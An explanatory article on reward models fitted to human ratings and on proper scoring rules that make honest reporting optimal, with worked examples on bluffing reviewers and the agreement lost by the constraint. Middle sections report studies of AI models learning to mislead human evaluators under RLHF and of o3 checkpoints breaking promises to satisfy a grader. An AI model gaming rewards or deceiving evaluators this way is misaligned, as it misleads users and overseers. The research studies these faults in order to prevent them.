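# What a Reward Loses in Agreement with Human Raters When It Is Built to Resist Manipulation

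## Why can a reward fitted to human ratings be manipulated?

In machine learning, a reward is a number that grades a response or steers the training of the system that wrote it. Developers of language models (systems that generate text) want this number to follow human judgement, but people cannot score every response a training run produces. Developers therefore collect ratings for a sample of responses, fit a function that predicts the ratings, and use it in place of the raters. Training a model against this learned reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

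A learned reward can agree closely with its raters and still give a higher score to a guess presented as knowledge than to one reported honestly. One remedy is to limit the choice, before fitting, to reward functions that score honest reporting highest. This restriction usually reduces agreement with the raters, because people don't rate with incentives in mind. The size of the reduction depends partly on mathematics and partly on how people rate.

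### From ratings to a reward

Raters supply either scores, say from 1 to 10, or choices between two responses. With scores, the reward r(x) is fitted to the ratings y by ordinary regression, which minimizes the average of (r(x) − y)². Here x is the response together with any other input to the reward, such as the question or a reference answer.

Choices need a further step, since no rater has written down a number to predict. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also use. It sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B at

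1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

so that equal rewards mean an even chance and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The fit adjusts r until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. With either kind of data, a reward chosen only to match the raters is a *free fit*: no condition about incentives enters.

A reward's *fidelity* is its agreement with its raters. The strictest measure is squared error, the average of (r(x) − y)², where r(x) is the reward's score and y is the rating. It is zero only when every score equals its rating. Pearson correlation measures how nearly scores and ratings lie on a straight line, so it ignores a constant shift or a change of scale. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it depends only on order. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses Spearman correlation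 after averaging the raters' scores for each item. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs in which the response the rater chose also has the higher reward; guessing gets 50%.

These measures can give very different results for the same reward. A reward that adds two points to every rating has a squared error of 4, but both correlations equal 1 and its preference accuracy is perfect.

### A reviewer who has not read the proof

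Suppose a reviewer must say whether a mathematical proof is correct, and 80% of the proofs are correct. Raters who know the truth give 8 out of 10 to a confident correct verdict, 3 to a confident wrong one and 4 to "I don't know". The numbers are invented, but the setting is a simplified version of the one in *Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024), where students review each other's homework and someone must grade the reviews. Wu and Hartline assume that a reviewer either knows the truth about a point or knows only how often it holds. The table shows what a reviewer of the second kind, who has not read the proof, can expect.

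| Report | Score if the proof is correct (80%) | Score if it is flawed (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| "Incorrect" | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Asserting "correct" earns 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7 on average, while admitting ignorance earns 4. The difference of 3 is the *bluffing profit*, the expected score a reviewer gains by asserting a guess instead of admitting ignorance. Even the worse guess, "incorrect", also earns 4 on average.

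The 80% matters little, because under these ratings "I don't know" is never the best thing to write, whatever the reviewer believes. If the reviewer thinks a verdict has probability p of being right, asserting it has an expected score of 3 + 5p, which exceeds the 4 for "I don't know" when p is above 0.2. One of two opposite verdicts always has a probability of at least one half, so asserting that one has an expected score of at least 5.5.

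Replacing "I don't know" with "correct" is a *manipulation*, a change that raises a response's score without adding relevant truth or information. A free fit rewards it in full. Given enough ratings, the fit converges to 8, 3 and 4. Its squared error against the average rater is then zero and its correlations are perfect, but the gain from bluffing is still 3. Collecting more ratings only makes the estimates of these same numbers more precise.

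Each rating may look reasonable by itself, since a correct verdict is useful, a wrong one misleads, and an admission of ignorance doesn't help anyone decide. But raters grade a report against the one outcome that occurred, whereas the reviewer chooses the report before knowing the outcome and weighs every possible outcome by its probability. A *proper* scoring rule gives the highest expected score for reporting what one actually believes, and nothing about rating leads people towards such a rule.

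### How raters treat admitted ignorance

Real raters can be harsher on refusals than the invented ones. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 answers each to general questions and asked them to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct, some were deliberately false, and in four of the five groups, two or four were refusals. In the group that saw two refusals without a reason, average satisfaction was 3.75 for correct answers, 2.98 for false ones and 1.23 for refusals. Giving a reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised the average for refusals to 1.91. Among people who saw four refusals, giving a reason made no statistically significant difference.

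On those averages, a system gains 1.75 points by answering even when it is certain to be wrong. If it has an 80% chance of being right, the gain is about 2.4 points on a scale that spans four. Participants in the same group rated the false answers less accurate than the correct ones, 3.06 against 3.86, so the false answers had not simply fooled everyone.

Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with the proof reviewer. Nobody told participants which answers were false, and raters who knew might well have marked them lower. The ratings also measured satisfaction, which is only one thing a rater might be asked to judge. Afterwards, however, participants tended to agree (4.12 out of 5) that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and their overall opinion of the system did not differ significantly between groups. A reward fitted to ratings of single responses would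 reflect the lower marks they gave individual refusals, but not their approval of refusing as a policy.

Older work supports this and suggests a second cause. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one set of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of model outputs and another set mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it far less. In another test, crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the text was assertive, and assertiveness had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. So a confident wrong answer may keep a decent score partly because the rater misses the mistake.

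Fitted rewards inherit raters' preference for answers without hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched datasets of human preferences for hedges such as "I'm not sure" and found them in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Despite this small gap, a reward model trained on those datasets gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86, in a test that scored only the opening phrase of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, several of them near the top of a current leaderboard. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it had no hedge. Adding a hedge before the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at identifying it by 22.6% on average.

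### What changes when a system maximises the score

Once developers train a system on a reward, the reward's faults affect what the system writes as well as how its responses are graded. In the standard procedure described in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system samples responses, the learned reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to raise the score, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The system can come to exploit the reward's faults without understanding anything about its raters. If a model that reviews proofs sometimes writes "correct" instead of "I don't know", those responses score 7 on average instead of 4, and training makes them more frequent.

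One reason a reward fitted to human ratings can be manipulated is that it may extrapolate badly. Raters have scored only some kinds of response, and training may lead the system to produce kinds they never saw, for which the reward was fitted on little relevant data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a reward-model generalisation gap, meaning that the reward predicts preferences well on the original data and worse on the outputs of the optimised system. The best-known experiment on this gap, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold reward first rose as training moved the system away from its starting point, and then declined. Such a decline is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that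 a reward which exceeds the true one by a constant ranks all outputs correctly, so using it to choose the best of many samples does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

The bluff is an example of the other kind of fault, in which the reward predicts the raters' scores correctly but those scores favour the wrong behaviour. New ratings of new responses can correct bad extrapolation, but they do not remove the reward for bluffing. Gao's design could not have revealed this fault either, because a gold model that stands in for the raters would count a bluff they like as an improvement. Detecting it requires a separate check of whether the responses are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports such a check, in which training raised human approval without necessarily raising correctness, and the evaluators'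 error rate on question answering rose from 42.9% to 58.5%.

There is also some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models attend to whatever grades them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents in which the grader rewarded one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then swapped the preferences and compared behaviour. Later versions tended more towards what the grader rewarded. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task,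 and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The trend was weaker and the evidence mixed on two of the four main coding evaluations. The grader in the documents was an automatic code checker, so the finding is not specifically about rewards fitted to human ratings, but it suggests that a model late in training may act on its beliefs about what is rewarded, without first having to discover it by trial and error.

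The reviewer, the system that receives the score, may try to manipulate the fitted reward. A rater may also misreport to pull it towards a personal preference. A proper scoring rule removes the reviewer's reason to bluff but treats the ratings as honest. A *strategyproof* method of combining ratings prevents raters from gaining by misreporting but does not address manipulation by the reviewer.

### The cost of the constraint

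Consider all the rewards that use a given set of inputs, and call this set F. Within it lies the *incentive-compatible family* H, which contains the rewards that satisfy a stated condition making honesty the best strategy. With L(r) for the average squared error of reward r against the raters, the *cost of the constraint* is

(smallest L(r) in H) − (smallest L(r) in F).

The loss in agreement cannot be negative, because every member of H also belongs to F. Disagreement among the raters doesn't affect it, because the scatter of individual ratings around the average rating m(x) adds the same amount to both terms. The best free reward is m(x) itself, so the loss equals the average of (r(x) − m(x))² for the member r of H that comes closest to m.

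How much agreement with human raters a reward loses depends on the measure and on the mix of responses, and the loss can be small even when incentives change a lot. One crude fix to the reviewer's table raises the score for "I don't know" from 4 to 7, so that someone who has read nothing no longer gains by bluffing. The order of the three scores stays the same, so Spearman correlation and preference accuracy don't fall. Squared error rises in proportion to how often reviewers say "I don't know". If one review in a hundred says it, the increase is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09.

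An observed gap between a constrained reward and a free one may have little to do with the constraint. Someone may have picked a convenient member of H when a better one was available. There may have been too few ratings to find the best member of either set, in which case the measured gap can be too large or too small. Or the two rewards may have had different inputs. Suppose every reviewer writes "correct", and the ratings are then 8 four times in five and 3 otherwise. A reward with no access to the truth about the proof can do no better than a constant 7, with a mean squared error of 4, while a reward with that access has no error. If only the free reward has that access, the gap includes 4 points of error that the honesty constraint did not cause.

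## Which rewards make honest reporting the best strategy?

A scoring rule S(r, θ) assigns a number to each combination of a report r and an outcome θ. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proof is correct, with θ = 1 for yes and θ = 0 for no, and let the report be a probability of yes. Someone who believes that the answer is yes with probability q expects the report r to earn

q × S(r, 1) + (1 − q) × S(r, 0).

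The rule is proper if the honest report, r = q, gives the highest expected score, whatever q is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. A constant score is proper but not strictly proper, because every report gets the same score.

### Why every proper rule comes from a convex curve

The quadratic rule, S(r, θ) = 1 − (θ − r)², is a standard example. The table shows its expected reward for someone who is 80% sure the answer is yes.

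| Report | Score if yes (80%) | Score if no (20%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Honest reporting is the best strategy here, but a small change to the formula would make it worse than exaggerating. If the score is 1 minus the absolute difference between θ and r, the same person expects a score of 0.68 from reporting 0.8 and 0.80 from reporting 1, so they should exaggerate.

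To see what separates the two rules, fix a report and vary the belief. The expected score is then a straight line in q, running from S(r, 0) at q = 0 to S(r, 1) at q = 1, and each report has its own line. Let G(q) be the expected score of an honest person with belief q. If the rule is proper, no line passes above G(q) at q, so G follows the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never bends downwards. The line for report r touches this edge at q = r and never rises above it, so it is the tangent there. A tangent at r has height G(r) + G'(r)(q − r), where G' is the slope of the curve. Putting the actual outcome in place of q gives

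S(r, θ) = G(r) + G'(r)(θ − r).

Conversely, if S is defined by this formula from any convex G, no report has a higher expected reward than the honest one. At belief q, a report's expected reward is the height of its tangent at q. Every tangent to a convex curve lies on or below the curve, and the honest report's tangent touches it at q. Where G has a corner, the tangent can take any slope between those on the two sides.

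For the quadratic rule, G(q) = 1 − q + q² and the slope is 2q − 1. At 0.8 the curve has height 0.84 and slope 0.6, so the reward is 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.96 for a yes and 0.84 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.36 for a no, as in the table. The expected loss from reporting r instead of q is the vertical gap at q between the curve and its tangent at r, which is (q − r)² for this rule.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper rules for finitely many outcomes in 1956, and Hendrickson and Buehler extended his result in 1971. Savage published his account of the same representation that year. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) proved a general version for any kind of outcome. They require scores to be finite, except that a forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened may score minus infinity. Within that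 limit, any convex curve yields a proper rule, so a designer can make the curve steep in one region and nearly flat in another, and need not treat yes and no alike.

### Which operations keep a rule proper

Suppose S₁ and S₂ are both proper. An honest report maximises the expected value of each, so it also maximises the expected value of a × S₁ + b × S₂ for any non-negative weights a and b. The new curve, aG₁ + bG₂, is also convex. Proper rewards therefore form what mathematicians call a convex cone. A designer may also add any amount that depends only on the outcome, because the report can't change that amount.

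Limiting scores to a range such as 0 to 1 reduces the cone to a bounded set, but the average of any two members still belongs to the set. Finding the member with the smallest squared error against a set of ratings is therefore a convex problem, so a search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

A nonlinear change of scale can remove the incentive to report honestly. Squaring the quadratic score, for example, keeps all individual scores in the same order, but someone who is 80% sure then expects a score of about 0.76 from an honest report and 0.80 from claiming certainty. So a developer can't freely stretch parts of a proper rule's scale to match the raters' and expect the rule to stay proper. The same problem arises in meteorology, where meteorologists often divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery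 point out that these "skill scores" are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

### Six numbers for "yes", "no" and silence

People who review a proof in prose seldom state probabilities. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied homework reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes and found that a review either took a position on a point or gave no information about it. They therefore let a reviewer report "yes", "no" or nothing on each fact. They keep Wu and Hartline's assumption that a reviewer is either certain or knows only the prior p, the share of cases in which the answer is yes.

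A rule for one fact then consists of six numbers, one for each report and outcome. It is proper if the numbers satisfy six inequalities:

- When the answer is yes, "yes" earns at least as much as "no" and at least as much as silence: S(yes, 1) ≥ S(no, 1) and S(yes, 1) ≥ S(silence, 1).
- When the answer is no, "no" earns at least as much as the other two: S(no, 0) ≥ S(yes, 0) and S(no, 0) ≥ S(silence, 0).
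- Under the prior, silence earns at least as much on average as either guess: p × S(silence, 1) + (1 − p) × S(silence, 0) is at least p × S(yes, 1) + (1 − p) × S(yes, 0), and at least p × S(no, 1) + (1 − p) × S(no, 0).

Here the convex curve is made of three lines. The inequalities make the line for "no" highest at belief 0, the line for silence highest at p, and the line for "yes" highest at 1. The upper edge of three lines is convex, so any table that satisfies the inequalities can be extended to a proper rule for probabilities.

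The invented raters give 8 for a right verdict, 3 for a wrong one and 4 for "I don't know". These scores satisfy all four inequalities about certainty, and guessing "incorrect" earns no more than saying "I don't know". They violate only the sixth inequality, because guessing "correct" earns 3 more than saying "I don't know", which is the bluffing profit.

### The V-shaped rule

Among the tables that pass, one has received particular attention. For a prior of 0.8 it looks like this:

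| Report | Score if correct (80%) | Score if flawed (20%) | Expected score under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.625 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Incorrect" | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The lines for the two verdicts cross at the prior, p, and the higher of the two forms a V. In general, for p of at least one half, "yes" earns θ/(2p) and "no" earns 1 − θ/(2p); for smaller p the two swap roles. The unexpected verdict earns more when it is right, because a reviewer who finds a flaw in a proof has learned more than one who confirms what was already likely.

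Lu and colleagues credit the rule to Li and others, who showed in 2022 that it is the best rule for motivating someone to put effort into finding out the truth. A reviewer who reads the proof and learns the truth expects a reward of 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, so reading is worth 0.2. Under the quadratic rule, with silence counted as a report of 0.8, reading is worth only 0.16.

Under the V-shaped rule, however, the inequalities about silence hold only with equality. A reviewer who has not read the proof expects 0.5 from every report, and so gains nothing by either bluffing or admitting ignorance. Raising both scores for silence to 0.52 would break the tie in favor of admitting ignorance, and reading would then be worth 0.18.

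### One fact or many

A review usually covers several facts, and the simplest way to combine their scores is a weighted average. The expected value of that average is the weighted average of the expected scores, so honest reporting on every fact is still the best strategy, even when the facts are correlated.

The alternative is to score only the fact on which the reviewer expects to do best, which a grader can do by letting the reviewer choose it. This rule is also proper, because the maximum of several convex functions is convex, but it creates very different incentives. Suppose there are ten facts, each with a prior of one half, so that the V-shaped rule gives 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for silence. Under averaging, a reviewer who knows one fact scores 0.55 and one who knows all ten scores 1. If only the best-known fact counts, both score 1. The first discovery then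 adds 0.5 to the score instead of 0.05, and the other nine add nothing.

A rule that scores only the best-known fact could give full marks for one easy fact, and Wu and Hartline also consider filtering out easy points such as clarity. Averaging also helps when fitting a rule to ratings, because averages of proper rules form a convex set. Lu and colleagues warn that the fitting problem may not be convex for rules that score only the best-known fact.

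### From a text to a list of facts

All of this requires facts and verdicts, but a review is prose. If a language model grades a student's review by comparing it with the instructor's, fabricated comments may have a higher expected score than honest ones. Wu and Hartline use the language model only to read the reviews and take the scores from a table. Their procedure starts with the instructor's reviews of several submissions to the same assignment.

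1. The language model summarises the instructor's reviews into a list of points, such as "the base case is correct". In the version by Lu and colleagues, it also writes the opposite of each statement and groups the pairs by meaning, so that praise and criticism of the base case count as one fact.
2. For every instructor review and every point, the model answers whether the review agrees, disagrees or does not address the point. These answers serve as the truth.
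3. The share of submissions for which a point holds becomes its prior.
4. The model answers the same question about the student's review, which turns it into a "yes", a "no" or silence on each point.
5. A proper table converts each verdict into a score, and an average or the best-known fact gives the total. Where the instructor did not address a point, Lu and colleagues use the score the student would expect if the truth were drawn from the prior.

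Suppose the instructor has reviewed ten submissions and found the base case correct in eight and the induction step correct in five. A student writes that the base case of one submission is wrong and that the handwriting is neat, which counts as a "no" on the base case and silence on the induction step. If the instructor also found the base case wrong, the V-shaped scores are 1 for the base case and 0.5 for the induction step, and the average is 0.75. If the instructor found the base case correct, its score drops to 0.375 and the average to about 0.44. The remark about handwriting has no effect because handwriting is not on the list.

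### What Wu and Hartline prove

Under the first guarantee, honest reporting remains the best strategy if, for every text a student might submit, the language model misreads the verdict less than half the time. The theorem assumes that the model reads the instructor's reviews perfectly. Lu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that instructors often state their opinions clearly.

The V-shaped rule shows why the model's error rate must be below one half. A reviewer who knows that a proof is flawed writes "incorrect". If the model classifies this as "correct" 40% of the time, the reviewer's expected score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, which is still above the 0.5 for silence. If the error rate were above one half, the reviewer would expect a higher score for saying nothing.

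An error rate below one half does not make honest reporting the best strategy under every proper table. For example, with a prior of one half, a table that gives 1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one and 0.99 for silence satisfies all six inequalities. But when the model inverts 40% of verdicts, a reviewer who knows the answer expects 0.6 from stating it and 0.99 from staying silent. The guarantee is safest for rules like the V-shaped one, which set the score for silence midway between the scores for the two verdicts.

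The second guarantee is that a student reviewer with no information can never expect to earn more than "I don't know" would earn if read correctly. This holds even if the model misreads the review, because the model turns whatever the student writes into "yes", "no" or silence, and under the prior none of these earns more on average than silence.

This argument depends on the fact that in step 4 the model is given the student's review and a point from the list, but not the instructor's review of that submission. If it were given both reviews, it might score a vague remark as agreement with whatever the instructor had written, which would reward students for being vague.

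The prior also has to be right. If the V-shaped rule assumes that 60% of proofs are correct when the real figure is 80%, a reviewer who says "correct" without reading the proof earns 0.67 on average, while one who says nothing earns 0.5. This is less of a danger within one assignment, even though each assignment in the data of Lu and colleagues has only six to eight submissions. The prior is calculated from the same submissions that reviewers receive, so the share that are correct is exactly the chance that a randomly assigned one is correct. The danger is greater when someone estimates priors on one set of responses and uses them on another, as a developer would in training a model.

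### Where the guarantees stop

**Partial confidence.** The six inequalities don't cover a reviewer who is neither certain nor ignorant. Suppose 80% of proofs are correct, and after a quick look a reviewer thinks this one is correct with probability 0.7. Under the V-shaped rule, "correct" has an expected score of 0.44, silence 0.5 and "incorrect" 0.56. The reviewer's best strategy is therefore to call the proof incorrect while believing it is probably correct. This is honest as a report about probabilities, since "incorrect" in effect means "less likely than usual to be correct", but taken literally it misstates the reviewer's belief.

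*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also distinguishes between honestly reporting credences, which the literature on scoring rules mainly addresses, and honestly asserting facts, which language models do in conversation.

A different proper table avoids the problem in this case. If the invented raters' score for "I don't know" rises from 4 to 7, as in the crude fix above, the reviewer should say "correct" only when more than 80% sure and "incorrect" only when less than 20% sure. With a belief of 0.7, the best report is "I don't know". Reading the proof is then worth 1 point out of a range of 5, or 0.2 of the range, the same as under the V-shaped rule. So the choice of incentive-compatible reward can matter as much as whether the reward is incentive-compatible at all.

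Lu and colleagues observe that mistakes in the summary do not affect truthfulness, because the rule stays proper even if the list contains the wrong points. But the rule would also stay proper if the list contained only irrelevant points, and then it would be useless. A student gets no credit for finding an error that the instructor never mentions, and no penalty for inventing one. In the theorems, the reference counts as the truth, so where the instructor is predictably wrong, the student does best to report the instructor's opinion rather than the truth.

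The facts concern the homework under review, so the review's own tone, order and polish don't affect the score. This prevents one common form of manipulation. But raters may legitimately value these qualities, and no choice of the six numbers would make a reward of this kind account for them.

A student might find wording that the language model reliably misinterprets. The gain is limited, because the wording can only produce one of the three verdicts, and the honest verdict already has the highest expected score. But the guarantee covers only the verdict the model extracts, so if a nonsense string reliably registers as "the base case is wrong", a student who knows the base case is wrong can submit the nonsense and receive full credit. Neither theorem would apply if a text could change how the model reads the instructor's review or make the program return a number outside the table.

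**Influence on the outcome.** Scoring rules normally assume that a report does not affect the outcome it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) drops this assumption and finds that a forecaster who maximises a proper score may misreport. In the paper's toy model, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. Homework reviews would have the same problem if the instructor read the student's review before writing the reference.

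**Unstable beliefs.** When the reviewer is a language model, it may have no single belief to report. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' probability forecasts are coherent, meaning consistent with one another, and found that their coherence depends on the prompt, even for the same events. Forecasts for the shortest horizon were significantly more coherent when the prompt covered the next three days than when it covered the next two. For the model GPT-OSS-120B, randomness in individual responses did not appear to be the main cause.

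A proper reward has some effect in training even if the system has no belief about the answer. For cases the system cannot tell apart, an algorithm that raises the average score over many cases favours the report that fits how often the answer is actually yes.

### People who misreport under a truthful rule

People may not report honestly even when a proper rule makes honesty the best strategy. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with a task in which the researchers knew the right answer. They told students the chance that a computer would pick a red urn rather than a blue one (for example, eight in ten), then asked them to report how likely red was. An honest participant only had to repeat the number.

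The quadratic rule set each participant's chance of winning $8. Someone who reported a 0.8 probability of red had a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Paying in money gives people who dislike risk a reason to move their reports towards 0.5, and paying in chances removes that reason. All participants read that an accurate report would give them the largest chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances for each possible report.

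In the group that saw the exact chances, 41.5% of reports were false, compared with 21.7% in the group that did not. When the true chance was not one half, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. In these cases, the informed group's false reports tended towards the middle. Of these false reports, 53.7% lay between the truth and one half, and 32.6% lay on the other side of the truth, towards the nearer extreme.

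Both groups had the same task, so confusion about it can't explain the difference. Another group started without the numbers but learned after each round what chance their reports had earned them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. When people had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, false reports no longer tended towards the middle, but 32.5% of reports were still false. In a separate test, 162 people chose between the lotteries with no question about beliefs, and most did not choose the one with the best overall chance.

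The quadratic rule penalizes such mistakes only slightly. Someone who knows that the chance is 0.8 and reports 0.7 reduces the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%. In exchange, the chance of winning with a blue urn rises from 36% to 51%, which may appeal to anyone who wants some protection against the less likely outcome. When Danz and colleagues tried the older version of the rule, which pays in money, false reports were again more common among people who saw the numbers than among those who didn't (39.2% against 25.6%). *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), their later review of the experimental evidence, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

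Any scoring rule built from a smooth convex curve penalizes small misreports only slightly, because a tangent stays close to the curve near the point where it touches. Danz and colleagues suggest asking coarser questions, with a larger loss for a wrong choice. A score table with three reports does this for people who know the answer. Under the V-shaped rule with a prior of 0.8, a reviewer who knows that a proof is correct loses 0.125 out of 0.625 by staying silent and 0.25 by calling it incorrect, and has no slightly dishonest option. But a reviewer who knows nothing about the proof loses nothing by bluffing, so a designer who wants reviewers to admit ignorance has to set the score for silence above the minimum that properness requires.

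## How far are human ratings from the nearest proper reward?

With unlimited ratings, developers would know the exact average rating of each report in each situation, and a free fit would reproduce those averages. If the averages violate one of the properness inequalities, every proper reward must differ from them somewhere, and more ratings cannot remove the difference.

### Why the cost is a squared distance

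A scoring table for one fact has six numbers, so it is a point in six-dimensional space. The raters' averages are one such point, m, and the proper tables form a convex cone. The squared distance between two tables is the average squared difference between their scores, with each combination of report and truth weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The best proper table is the point of the cone closest to m, called the projection of m onto the cone. If every combination occurs in the data, there is exactly one such point.

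Individual ratings scatter around their averages. For an individual rating y and any table s,

average of (y − s)² = average of (y − m)² + average of (m − s)².

Expanding the square also gives a cross term, 2(y − m)(m − s), which averages to zero because, within each combination, m − s is fixed and y − m averages zero by the definition of m. The first term on the right is rater noise, which doesn't depend on s. The second is the squared distance from s to the raters' averages, and its smallest value over the proper tables is the squared error that the constraint adds.

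*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) makes the same split for straight lines fitted to curved relationships, and calls the two parts noise and nonlinearity. In both analyses the misfit is systematic, so more data does not remove it.

The squared distance from m to the nearest proper table is zero if the raters' averages are already proper, because m then lies inside the cone. It is never more than the variance of the raters' averages, because a constant score is proper and the best constant's squared distance from m equals that variance.

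*On the risk of convex-constrained least squares estimators under misspecification* (Fang and Guntuboyina, 2017) states a Pythagorean inequality for projections onto convex sets. Here it means that, for any proper table z, the squared distance from m to z is at least the squared distance from m to the nearest proper table plus the squared distance from that table to z. So when someone has chosen a proper reward for convenience, part of its error comes from the constraint and the rest from the choice.

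### The corrected table

The invented raters from earlier give 8 for a right verdict, 3 for a wrong one and 4 for silence. The loss in agreement depends on how often each combination occurs, so the example also needs frequencies. As before, 80% of the proofs are correct. In the table, "yes" means the reviewer calls the proof correct.

| Report and truth | Frequency | Raters' average | Effect of one extra point on the bluffing profit | Nearest proper score |
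|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", correct | 0.45 | 8 | +0.8 | 6.87 |
| "Yes", flawed | 0.05 | 3 | +0.2 | 0.46 |
| Silence, correct | 0.32 | 4 | −0.8 | 5.59 |
| Silence, flawed | 0.08 | 4 | −0.2 | 5.59 |
| "No", correct | 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| "No", flawed | 0.07 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The raters' scores violate only the inequality that should stop an uninformed reviewer from bluffing "yes". Removing the gain of 3 from bluffing requires lowering the scores for "yes", raising the scores for silence, or both.

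Moving a score by d points adds its frequency times d² to the squared error, and changes the profit by d times the number in the fourth column. The cheapest correction therefore moves each score in proportion to that number divided by the frequency. Ignoring signs, the ratios are 0.8/0.45 = 1.78 and 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the two "yes" scores, and 0.8/0.32 = 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 for the two silence scores. Moving every score by exactly its ratio would reduce the profit by

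0.8 × 1.78 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 4.72.

The profit has to fall by only 3, so each score moves by 3/4.72 = 0.635 times its ratio. The score for a right "yes" falls by 1.13 points, the score for a wrong "yes" falls by 2.54, and the score for silence rises by 1.59 whatever the correct answer is. These changes add 0.635² × 4.72 = 3²/4.72 = 1.91 to the squared error.

This calculation used only one of the six inequalities, so the result needs checking against the other five. For a correct proof, "yes" earns 6.87, more than silence (5.59) or "no" (3). For a flawed one, "no" earns 8, more than silence (5.59) or "yes" (0.46). Guessing "no" without reading earns 4 on average, less than silence. The table satisfies every inequality, so it is the nearest proper table, and the constraint causes a loss in agreement of 1.91.

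The score for a wrong "yes" falls furthest because such reports are rare in the data but more common among bluffers. Reviewers who write "yes" are wrong one time in ten, since many of them have read the proof, while someone who bluffs is wrong two times in ten. Lowering the score for a wrong "yes" therefore hurts bluffers more than it hurts the reviewers in the data.

### How much agreement is left

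The raters' average scores have a variance of 4.40, so the constraint removes 1.91/4.40, or 43%, of the variation that a reward could reproduce. The correlation between the nearest proper table and the raters' averages is the square root of the remaining share, √0.567 = 0.75. No proper table has a higher correlation, because a proper table stays proper when it is shifted or stretched, so the one closest to the averages is also the one most correlated with them.

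The correction barely affects measures based on order. Wherever the raters' averages differ between two reports, the corrected table ranks them the same way, so preference accuracy on those pairs stays at 100%. The Spearman correlation is 0.97, and it is below 1 only because the corrected table separates reports that the raters scored equally. Because the order changes so little, a test of order cannot establish that a reward is proper. Fein and colleagues ask that an unbiased reward rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. The invented raters meet this requirement and also place silence between right and wrong verdicts, but they still reward a bluff with 3 points.

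Rater noise makes the loss look smaller in relative terms. If individual ratings scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the free reward has an error of 2.25 against individual ratings and a correlation of 0.81 with them, while the proper reward has an error of 4.16 and a correlation of 0.61. Noisier raters would increase both errors by the same amount, so the difference would still be 1.91.

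Other proper rewards are further away, and the Pythagorean inequality shows how much of their error comes from the choice:

| Proper reward | Squared distance from the raters | Part due to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest proper table | 1.91 | 0 |
| V-shaped rule, stretched to 0–10 | 2.53 | 0.62 |
| Raters' scores with silence raised to 7 | 3.60 | 1.69 |
| Constant score of 6 | 4.40 | 2.49 |
| Raters' scores after properization | 5.20 | 3.29 |

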